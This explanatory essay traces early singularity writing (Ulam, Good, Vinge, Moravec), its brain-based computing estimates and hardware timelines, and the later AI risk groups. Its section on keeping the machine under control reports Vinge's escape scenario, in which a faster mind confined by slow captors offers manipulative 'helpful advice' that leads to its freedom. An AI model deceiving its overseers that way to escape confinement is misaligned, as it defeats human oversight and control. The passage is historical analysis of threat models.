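# The early singularity literature, its brain-based AI timelines, and why later AI risk communities often dropped them

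## What was meant by the singularity, and what did brains have to do with it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which technological change outruns human prediction or control, usually because greater-than-human intelligence has begun to drive it. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, a few mathematicians, roboticists, inventors and science-fiction writers argued that such a point was coming, and several predicted when. They often did this by estimating how much computing a human brain does, then extending the trend in computer power to find the year when computers would match it. A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, expressed as either a single year or a spread of probabilities. That level was usually human-level AI (or artificial general intelligence, AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any cognitive task a person can, though forecasters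 defined it differently.

From 2000 onwards, groups formed that came to see such machines as a danger and to study that danger. One of them had "singularity" in its name. But these groups came to rely mostly on other arguments and other ways of estimating when advanced AI would arrive.

### The word

The earliest use of "singularity" that later writers cite is in Ulam (1958), *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of the mathematician who did much to shape the early electronic computer. Ulam, his friend of 25 years, recalled a conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Both seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them.

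The remark is a single sentence in a memoir of nearly fifty pages. It follows von Neumann's worry that future societies might stop valuing abstract science, and it mentions neither machines nor intelligence. It is a friend's paraphrase of an undated conversation, and Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in a letter that the memoir's first draft was "written in haste". The remark is therefore weak evidence of what von Neumann expected, and no evidence that he expected superhuman AI.

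Von Neumann did think hard about brains. Three pages later, Ulam describes how von Neumann's work on computing led him to the nervous system and to a theory of automata that he did not live to finish. His short book *The Computer and the Brain*, which compares the two, came out in 1958, after his death. But Ulam did not connect the nervous system to the singularity, as other people later did.

One of those people was Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. In the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the coming transition to the "knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" and called it a singularity (passage reproduced in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*). In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Ulam's sentence and said he thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of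 the singularity. Vinge (2005) later explained in a talk that he chose the word because a singularity in mathematics is a place where some regularity breaks down, without anything necessarily becoming infinite, and in physics it is a place where the rules change, making what lies beyond harder to know.

### Three ideas under one name

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different claims. Yudkowsky (2007), a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

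The accelerating-change school holds that new technology speeds up further technological development, so the coming decades will bring more change than the past ones did, while most people expect roughly the same amount. The strong form of the claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can predict with fair precision when a technology such as AI will arrive. Yudkowsky's leading example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, author of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), who dates the singularity to 2045.

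Vinge represents the event-horizon school, which holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on them, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, just as a person would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move.

The intelligence-explosion school goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected a runaway process in which machines build better machines. In the strong version of this idea, Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If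 each improvement sets off 0.9 others, one initial improvement leads to about ten in total and the process dies out. If each sets off 1.1, the process keeps growing until it hits a physical limit.

Yudkowsky complained that the strong claims tend to conflict, even though the core claims support one another. Extending today's hardware curve unchanged to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both Vinge, who denies that prediction is possible, and Good's followers, who expect the curve to bend sharply upward. The taxonomy is useful, but Yudkowsky wrongly credits Vinge with coining the word "singularity", which Ulam had used in print 25 years before the *Omni* piece.

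The three ideas also depend on the brain to different degrees. A forecaster extrapolating a smooth curve needs a threshold for it to cross, and the brain's computing power is an obvious candidate. The intelligence explosion argument is that if machines can design better machines, a runaway follows. A person can accept that without having an opinion about the date or the brain. LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, broadly focuses on the intelligence explosion, according to its *Singularity* entry. So the later community took up an idea that did not need a brain-based date. Work on it continues in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which distinguishes a runaway in software alone from one that also needs better chip technology and one that needs more chip production as well.

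### The brain as a design and the brain as a measure

A neuron is a cell that carries signals to other cells. BrainFacts' *The Neuron* (2012) describes synapses as the contact points where neurons communicate. When a finger touches a hot pan, a sensory neuron carries a signal to the spinal cord, where the signal crosses synapses to other neurons that make the arm pull back.

Nobody knows exactly how many neurons a human brain has, but the usual figure is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains, which supports only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, points to between 61 and 73 billion. *On human nanoscale synaptome* estimates the number of synapses by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each, then halving the result, because every synapse joins two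 neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. With 80 billion neurons and, say, 5,000 synapses on each, that gives 200 trillion synapses.

Writers on machine intelligence put this organ to two quite different uses.

Some writers treated the brain as a design to imitate. The loosest imitation is the artificial neural network, a program made of simple units that each multiply incoming numbers by adjustable weights, add up the results and pass the sum on. Neuromorphic AI is any AI that borrows principles from the brain without copying a particular brain, and neuromorphic hardware means chips whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses. The closest imitation is whole brain emulation, or uploading, which means scanning one particular brain and running a model of it on a computer.

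Others used the brain to estimate how much computing power intelligence takes. The clearest early case is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in *Power and Presence* (1998) rated animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour, however that computer worked. Carlsmith (2020) asked the same kind of question two decades later in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*. The year of hardware parity is the year in which computers reach the brain's estimated computing power. A biological anchor, a more recent term, is any quantity from biology that a forecaster uses to estimate how much computation advanced AI will need.

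A writer could use the brain's computing power as a benchmark for AI without any interest in copying the brain's design. Vinge thought it "probably foolish" to expect human-equivalent intelligence before hardware matched the brain, but none of his four routes to superhuman intelligence required copying a brain: computers might "wake up", large networks and their users might wake up together, people might merge closely with their machines, or biologists might improve the brains people already have. Conversely, an engineer can borrow from the brain's design to build a small, useful neural network without any view on how many operations a brain performs.

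Much later confusion comes from failing to separate these two uses of the brain, as a design to copy and as a measure of how much computing is needed. An argument against one may not apply to the other. Critics of brain-like AI often point out that aeroplanes do not flap their wings. That is an argument about design, and a bird's weight and muscle power might still help an engineer estimate how much power flight takes. Similarly, if single neurons turn out to do far more computing than people believed, hardware will match the brain later than expected, but this doesn't show whether imitating neurons is a wise way to build a machine. Emulation involves both uses, which makes its estimates easy to mix up. A program that reproduces the working of every neuron may need vastly more computing than one that only matches what the brain can do. The claim that AI risk researchers dropped the brain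 can mean that they stopped treating it as a design or that they stopped using it to estimate computing needs.

### Units, and how a measure becomes a date

Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. He estimated that a robot vision program uses about 100 instructions to find one edge in an image, so finding 10,000 edges a second takes 1 MIPS. He put the whole brain's computing power at 100 million MIPS.

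Recent authors prefer FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. An artificial neuron that receives the numbers 3 and 2, with weights 0.5 and 4, computes 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 4 = 9.5. That takes two multiplications and one addition, or three FLOP. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second, while FLOP measures the total amount of work. A machine that runs at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a day does about 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. A forecaster may estimate the speed needed to run a human-level system, in FLOP/s, or the total work needed to create one, in FLOP.

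The speed in that example comes from Carlsmith, who summarized the work for Open Philanthropy, the funder that commissioned it. After consulting more than 30 experts and weighing four methods of estimation, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough to do tasks as well as the human brain. Moravec's figure of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second looks close, though the two are only roughly comparable because many computer instructions move data and do no arithmetic.

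A forecaster also needs a rate of progress to turn a measure into a date, and Moore's law supplied one. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Singularity writers often stretched this to cover computing power in general. Ten doublings multiply power by 1,024, so at that pace computers that are a thousand times too weak would be powerful enough in 20 years.

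Vinge reported that participants at a 1992 workshop disagreed enormously about how close computers were to matching the brain's computing power. One minority put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while another thought they might fall short by a factor of ten billion. The dispute over neuron counts is trivial by comparison. If computing power doubles every two years, those guesses give parity in about 2012 and about 2058. A ten-million-fold error in the estimate shifts the date by less than half a century, which helps explain why such forecasts could look more reliable than the estimates behind them. The calculation assumes that the doubling continues throughout, and Vinge doubted that it would in the pessimistic case. It also leaves out software. Vinge expected the programming to involve many false starts, so he expected thinking machines only after hardware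 had gone well past the brain.

### The AI risk communities

The groups that later made AI risk a field of research shared many people and ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. By MIRI's account, the original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had decided that aligning such AI with human values was a serious problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls a workshop on whole brain emulation in 2007,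 well before AI safety became a major focus there around 2011. FHI also helped start the group blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson as its main writers. Yudkowsky's posts became the starting material for LessWrong in February 2009, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. The groups' funding came in part from Open Philanthropy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, it began in 2011 as GiveWell Labs, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025.

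### Chronology

- 1958: Stanislaw Ulam, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*; John von Neumann, *The Computer and the Brain*
- 1965: I. J. Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*
- 1983: Vernor Vinge, *Omni* column
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, *Technological Singularity*
- 1998: Hans Moravec, *Power and Presence*
- 2000: Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence
- 2005: Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*; Future of Humanity Institute
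- 2006: Overcoming Bias
- 2007: Eliezer Yudkowsky, the three schools
- 2008: Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*
- 2009: LessWrong
- 2011: GiveWell Labs
- 2013: Machine Intelligence Research Institute (new name)
- 2014: Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence*; Open Philanthropy Project (new name)
- 2020: Joseph Carlsmith, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*
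- 2024: Future of Humanity Institute (closure); Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Nearer*
- 2025: Coefficient Giving (new name)

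## What kind of machine did I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge expect?

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is famous for its paragraph on the intelligence explosion, but most of the paper concerns the brain. Its longest section presents a theory of how groups of neurons hold memories and meanings. Good thought that anyone designing an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand "more about the human brain or human thought or both", and he expected the first such machine to contain a vast network of artificial neurons. Vernor Vinge, writing in 1993, mainly wanted to know when computers would be as powerful as a brain, and he said little about how brains work.

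### Good's theory of the brain

Good started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that the brain thinks with "cell assemblies". An assembly is a very large set of neurons that become active together for about half a second, then tire and stop firing. While active, it suppresses activity elsewhere in the cortex (the brain's outer layer), so one assembly dominates at a time. A word or a familiar phrase often has its own assembly, and a sentence that takes ten seconds to say would activate about twenty assemblies in sequence.

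Hebb's original version had no suppression. Peter Milner, another psychologist, pointed out that activity would then spread until a single assembly filled the whole cortex. He proposed that neurons inhibit their neighbours. Good preferred to add a control region deep in the brain that damps the cortex when it is too active and stimulates it when it is too quiet.

His main addition was the "subassembly", a smaller and more densely connected group of neurons inside an assembly. When an assembly breaks up, some of its subassemblies stay active, typically for about ten seconds. They act as a short-term memory and help determine which assembly fires next. On this theory, one thought leads to another largely because their assemblies share subassemblies.

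Good's example was a person who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. Suppose that each of the ten digits has one assembly. The current digit alone can't determine the next one, because in 3.14159265358 one 5 is followed by 9 and another by 3. But the last six digits may be enough, so that 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6 leads to 5. Good suggested that each digit leaves behind several subassemblies, which die out at different rates. The ones still active therefore show both which digits came recently and how long ago, and together they activate the next digit's assembly.

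Good acknowledged that the paper was speculative. He offered no blueprint and guessed at several of the numbers, including the share of the cortex that one word occupies (about a thirtieth). But he meant the theory to guide engineers. He doubted that evolution had left many useless features in the brain, so he thought its anatomy "very relevant" to the machine's design. A designer would still have to guess which features matter for thinking and which are only biochemistry. For example, Good suspected that the thinness of the cortex might be important. If mathematics could not settle the question, he suggested experiments on an artificial network of 50 by 10,000 by 10,000 neurons, after smaller trials. This thin sheet would have five billion neurons, as many as he thought the human cortex had.

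### Why the machine would be "ultraparallel"

Good expected the large computers of about 1980 to run at a billion pulses per second, and thought computers might reach a millionfold speed advantage over the brain. But the brain's neurons all work at once, while the computers of his day did very few things at a time. By his figures, a computer with that advantage would still be 5,000 times too slow if it dealt with five billion neurons one after another. He concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units operating simultaneously.

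Wiring up so many artificial neurons looked difficult, so Good suggested connecting them by radio. Each neuron could contain a tiny short-range transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and a closer match would make the connection stronger.

He also wanted parallelism for recall. He estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and that a computer could already store that many, but finding the right one was harder. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs, each with its own strength of association, and an ordinary computer would have to search long lists of them to find the word that best fits several clues. A neural network might follow many associations at once.

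Yet Good doubted that parallelism was strictly necessary. Neurons are unreliable, and some die during a person's lifetime, so the brain must get part of its efficiency from redundancy. A computer made of reliable parts might need far fewer operations per second than the brain performs. He still assumed a parallel machine, partly because it seemed wasteful to leave most of its components idle at any moment. But his doubt is serious for anyone who uses the brain as a measure, because counting the brain's operations may greatly overstate what a machine needs.

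Good made a similar concession about the number of parts. He wrote that a well-designed machine of 10<sup>9</sup> components might be "educable to ultra-intelligence", and so might a much more carelessly designed one of 10<sup>13</sup>. If better design can cut the number of components needed by a factor of ten thousand, the number of neurons in a brain gives only a loose idea of how large the machine must be.

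### Teaching it like a child

The machine would learn by changing the strengths of its artificial synapses. Good proposed that each synapse have a fixed set of possible strengths. When a synapse helped make a neuron fire, or helped keep one from firing, it would have a small chance of moving up a step. If it went unused for long enough, it would have a small chance of moving down. Without the downward steps, too many synapses would end up at full strength. If every use changed a synapse, the strengths would vary too quickly for the machine to be useful.

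A human teacher would then train the machine with positive and negative reinforcement, roughly as parents teach a child. Good thought the machine should be "something of a robot", perhaps with sight, touch and artificial limbs, because a teacher can more easily follow and correct concrete activity. He considered a baby's first achievement, becoming familiar with objects and sounds, more remarkable than anything the child does later, so he expected building a machine as intelligent as an ape to be most of the struggle.

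The machine would also need ordinary language, which would let its teacher instruct it quickly and later learn from it. Good also thought it very possible that scientific imagination depends more on something like natural language than on formal logic.

Good believed that handling language well meant storing meanings as well as words, because this required fewer links. If people can express every idea in a hundred ways, a brain that stored only the wordings would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to associate one idea with another, whereas a brain that stored meanings would need one. He thought a network with well-chosen settings could learn what words mean from experience, so engineers would not have to solve the philosophical problem of meaning first.

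### The price and the date

Good estimated that a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, which implies ten billion neurons. He did not expect anyone to raise the money. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good joked that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He thought funders were unlikely to provide more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, and might refuse even that until they had seen the machine work. He hoped that by about 1980 people and computers working closely together would achieve feats impressive enough to persuade funders to give large grants.

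B. V. Bowden raised a different economic objection on British television in 1962. He said there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could make it ultraintelligent for double the cost, and such a machine could then design better ones.

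Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He introduced his conclusions as mainly his own opinions. Although his design for the machine was based on the brain, he did not derive the date from the number of neurons, the cost or any trend in computing, and the paper gives no argument for the date that a reader could check or update.

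### Vinge's hardware curve

Vinge came to the subject through fiction. In a January 1983 *Omni* column, he predicted that people would "soon" create intelligences greater than their own, which made it impossible to write realistic stories about the far future. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He said in a 2001 *Locus* interview, also quoted in the *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction*, that he had first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He had realized that once machines reached human-equivalent intelligence, people would no longer supply the creative impetus, so what followed would be in some sense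 unknowable.

Ten years after the column, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying the same thing for the past thirty years. So that nobody could keep postponing his deadline, Vinge added that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

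Vinge based this prediction largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, for which he cited Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). Of his four routes to superhuman intelligence, only the biological improvement of the brain did not depend on that trend. Vinge saw the number of routes as another reason for confidence, since any one would be enough. But a slowdown in hardware would set back three of them at once, so their chances of success were not independent.

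To get a date for intelligent computers from the trend, Vinge needed to know how powerful the hardware had to be, and he used the brain as his guide. His evidence came from "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks", a workshop that Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of highly parallel supercomputers, held on 24–26 August 1992. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist in things other than brains and that algorithms are central to minds. Most accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's computing power in ten to forty years, between 2002 and 2032. One minority guessed the thousandfold shortfall mentioned earlier, and another, which thought a single neuron might do far more computing than most scientists believed, guessed the ten-billion-fold shortfall.

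If computing power doubles every two years, a wait of ten to forty years corresponds to a shortfall of between 32-fold and about a millionfold. The optimists' guess falls largely inside that range, so the dispute was really about how much a single neuron can compute. Vinge cited two papers on this, one of which, by Steen Rasmussen and colleagues, modelled computation in the neuron's internal scaffolding, which a count of neurons or synapses would miss.

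The workshop is weak evidence for the majority view. Vinge cited a personal communication from Kurt Thearling and did not say how many people took part or how many held each view. People who attend a meeting on how to build a thinking machine are also more likely than most to think it can be done soon, and Vinge remarked that the participants had little sympathy for arguments against machine intelligence.

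### Software, and what might go wrong

Vinge saw a "far-fetched possibility" that programmers could build a thinking machine before hardware matched the human brain, if they accepted a mind that ran slowly. But he thought it much more likely that the software would lag behind the hardware, because programmers would need to experiment.

The lag is hard to reconcile with his window. If parity came in 2032, at the end of the majority's range, and the software took longer still, intelligent computers would arrive after 2030. Even parity in 2020 would leave only ten years for the programming. Vinge did not say how long he expected the lag to be. His dates make more sense if parity came early or if one of the other routes led to superhuman intelligence first. A person with a very good computer interface, for example, would not need a machine equal to a brain.

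Vinge also thought there might never be a singularity if the pessimists were right about neurons, or if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right that machines could not have minds. In that case, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s. Each generation of chips is more complex to design than the last, and he thought engineers would eventually need to automate the design work, which they could not do without intelligent machines. People would be left with very powerful computers that never "woke up". They would probably see this period as a golden age, and it would also be "an end of progress".

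Vinge used the hardware trend to predict machine intelligence, but he thought the trend would continue only if machines became capable of difficult design work. If hardware fell short by a factor of ten billion, as the pessimists suggested, a reader could not simply extend the trend to find a later date, because it might have levelled off by then.

In 2005 Vinge called the singularity "not at all a sure thing", though he considered it the most likely non-catastrophic future. In 2007 he gave a talk titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

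### Amplifying people instead

Vinge thought that what he called intelligence amplification was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. It covers anything that helps people get or share information, from better computer interfaces to brain implants. He argued that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind, so extending one without changing how it works should be easier than finding out what a mind is and then building all of it. Vinge thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

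Vinge wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and he thought the internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did. He also thought a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A link to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place an enormous web of electrodes precisely, and adding such a channel without giving up an existing one would be far harder. He therefore proposed experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the connection as they formed.

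Good had imagined a milder form of partnership between humans and computers. Like Vinge, he discussed a chess player using a computer, which would do routine calculation quickly and accurately while the human supplied imagination. Good expected people to make do with such partnerships until the ultraintelligent machine arrived, whereas Vinge thought the partnerships themselves might lead to superhuman intelligence.

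### A design and a measure

Good and Vinge agreed that better-than-human machines would build even better machines, and Vinge quoted Good's paragraph on this with approval. Good studied the brain to work out what to build: a parallel network with adjustable synapses, suppression, memory spread over many neurons, and a childhood-like period of learning. Vinge mostly used the brain to set the level of computing power that hardware would have to reach.

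The division is not exact. Good used the brain as a measure, since his case for a parallel machine depends on counting neurons and comparing their speed with a computer's. Vinge recommended that work on AI and neural networks draw more closely on biology, including through hybrid systems in which living tissue would do what engineers could not yet reproduce. But he proposed using biology as a component, and he offered no theory of how the brain produces thought.

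Different discoveries would therefore weaken their arguments. If neuroscientists showed that subassemblies do not exist, much of Good's design would fail, but his argument for an intelligence explosion would not be affected. Good himself admitted that the first ultraintelligent machine might not use a large neural network, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would follow. Vinge's argument depends little on how neurons are arranged. But if each neuron turned out to do a million times more computing than he had assumed, intelligent computers could arrive decades later or, if hardware stopped improving first, never.

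### Keeping the machine under control

In his best-known sentence on the subject, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. As a safety plan, this condition is nearly circular, because a machine that willingly explains how to control it is already largely under control.

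Good had been more direct six years earlier in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a lecture for IBM that described an "explosion" that would begin once machines could design better machines (Good, 1959). He said it might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the matter, and that the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but he conceded that its value might be negative and that people might become redundant. He also asked whether such a machine could feel pain, and whether its owners should dismantle it when it became obsolete. He did not explain how to give a machine the right aim.

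Vinge complained that Good had described the runaway without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences". This is a little unfair to Good, given his 1959 lecture, though Vinge did go much further into why control would fail. He argued that a superhuman machine would not be a human tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines, physically or with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge objected by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. One minute for the captors would be almost two years for the prisoner, who would have ample time to devise "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The prisoner is only a faster human, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity", and a mind of a better kind would be even harder to confine.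 He doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight, and he thought people might compare to a strongly superhuman machine as dogs do to people.

Vinge believed that built-in rules would fail because any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less capable than one without them, so commercial and military competitors would choose the dangerous version. He thought legal bans would fail too, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a government that forbade it would merely ensure that someone else developed it first. The argument about rules depends on the claim that safety greatly reduces ability, which Vinge asserted without evidence. If the reduction turned out to be small, competition would favour the dangerous machine much less.

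Vinge thought people could still set the singularity's initial conditions, though, as with starting an avalanche, it might not be clear which nudge was best. He had hoped that intelligence amplification would be a safer way to start, because people would take part in the change. By the end of the essay he was no longer sure. He worried that it might create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

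## How did Hans Moravec get from the eye to a date for human-level machines?

Vinge took his hardware trend from Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose interest in the subject grew out of frustration with slow computers. As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec was trying to make a cart with a television camera drive itself around obstacles, and his program took several minutes to process each picture. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he complained that testing a change often took hours. Many ideas for improving the program would have stretched those runs to days or weeks. He concluded that AI researchers' computers were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at what it does best, such as seeing.

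He reworked that comparison for the next quarter century. The fullest version of the argument is in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998).

### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and roboticists had written programs that do a similar job. The retina has about 100 million neurons but sends its output to the brain through only about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre signals a difference in brightness in one small patch of the image, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or over time (motion). The retina processes about ten images per second.

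Robot vision programs took about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or motion in comparable video. The retina's work therefore comes to:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10<sup>9</sup> instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec then scaled up by size. He put the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, at about 100,000 times the size of the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

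Moravec's inputs are rough. He described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, so its volume is at most 0.05 cubic centimetres and the brain is at least 30,000 times as large. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he described a retina two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick, which makes the brain about 50,000 times as large. He also raised the number of instructions per detection from 100 to "a few hundred". The total still came to almost 100 million MIPS. This round number could easily be wrong by a factor of three even if the method is sound.

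### Two checks on the figure

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec used the match to test his estimate. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second on specialized chips, and chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to play the same way, one thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, so his estimate implied a near-even match.

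This is a weak test, because Moravec had no independent way to measure Kasparov's efficiency. If Deep Blue had needed 300,000 MIPS or 30 million, an efficiency of one in 300 or one in three might have seemed just as plausible. Deep Blue also won by searching enormous numbers of moves, which is not how people play, so the figure measures the computing power needed for one way of playing chess.

His other check used memory. Computers have usually had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed, since buyers find a machine with much less too limited and one with much more too slow. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes, which matches his estimate of 100 million MIPS. But Moravec assumed the one byte ("let's say"), and the ratio reflects what computer buyers want.

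### From a speed to a date

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's target, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He did not expect human-level AI then, because he thought nobody would use such a machine for it. A supercomputer cost tens of millions of dollars, and physicists needed it for simulations that nothing else could run, while "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" were already available for human work. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only once their "brains" cost about $1,000.

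Good had answered a similar objection from Bowden by saying that an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. Moravec agreed that machines would improve themselves, and had said so in 1978, but he ignored this when he chose his price. He also pointed out that developers can copy what one robot has learned into many others, which makes the first success worth much more than one artificial worker. A sponsor who took either point seriously might have paid for a supercomputer around 2008.

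To find when $1,000 would buy enough power, Moravec plotted the power and price of 150 calculating machines built between 1900 and 1997. Computing power for a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. According to Moravec, a personal computer in 1997 provided just over 100 MIPS, about a millionth of the power needed. A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings, which would take from 1997 until 2017 at one doubling a year, 2027 at one every 18 months and 2037 at one every two years. Moravec predicted the 2020s, and said home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

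Moravec knew that engineers doubted the trend could last. In the mid-1970s many had warned that chips with details three micrometres wide were near the limit, but the industry then sped up. He expected the warnings of 1996 to be wrong too, because laboratories already had possible replacements for the conventional transistor and companies had the money to perfect them.

Other AI researchers found it more believable that human-level machines would take a few centuries than a few decades, given how little the field had achieved. Moravec replied that AI had hardly been tried on better hardware. From 1960 to 1990 computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because laboratories, as their funding shrank, went from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to each program began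 to double every year, and programs that read text, recognized speech and drove vehicles across the country soon followed.

Cheap hardware alone would not make a machine human-level. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. He described computers as a flood slowly rising over this landscape, and expected it to cover the peaks within another half century, around 2050. In *Interview with Hans Moravec* (Robot Books.com, 1998), he answered "Patience" when the interviewer pointed out that human-level robots had been forty years away in 1988 and were still forty years away.

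His nearer-term predictions also moved later. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he thought a thousandfold increase in computer power over the next decade should allow robots with the senses and movement of a reptile. In 2000, he expected lizardlike robots "perhaps by 2010".

### How the estimate grew

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, gave his own history of the forecast:

| When | Brain's power, operations per second | Basis | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
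|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10<sup>12</sup> | Switching in neurons compared with switching in circuits | A million linked processors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| End of the 1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | Same | A supercomputer, if AI got as much effort as weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* (1988) | 10<sup>13</sup> | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
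| 1990s, for *Robot* | 10<sup>14</sup> | Retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

Moravec's memory of the prices differs a little from what he had published. In *Mind Children* he expected supercomputers costing $10 million to be powerful enough before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to catch up by 2030. Some later readers took the 2010 forecast as a prediction of AI itself.

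*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) contains the detailed calculation behind the earliest figure, which Moravec reached in two ways. The first was based on human vision. He assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina and is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image. At ten images per second, human vision would perform 10,000 such operations each second, each on an image of a million points. The PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. Moravec reduced this factor to 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the image.

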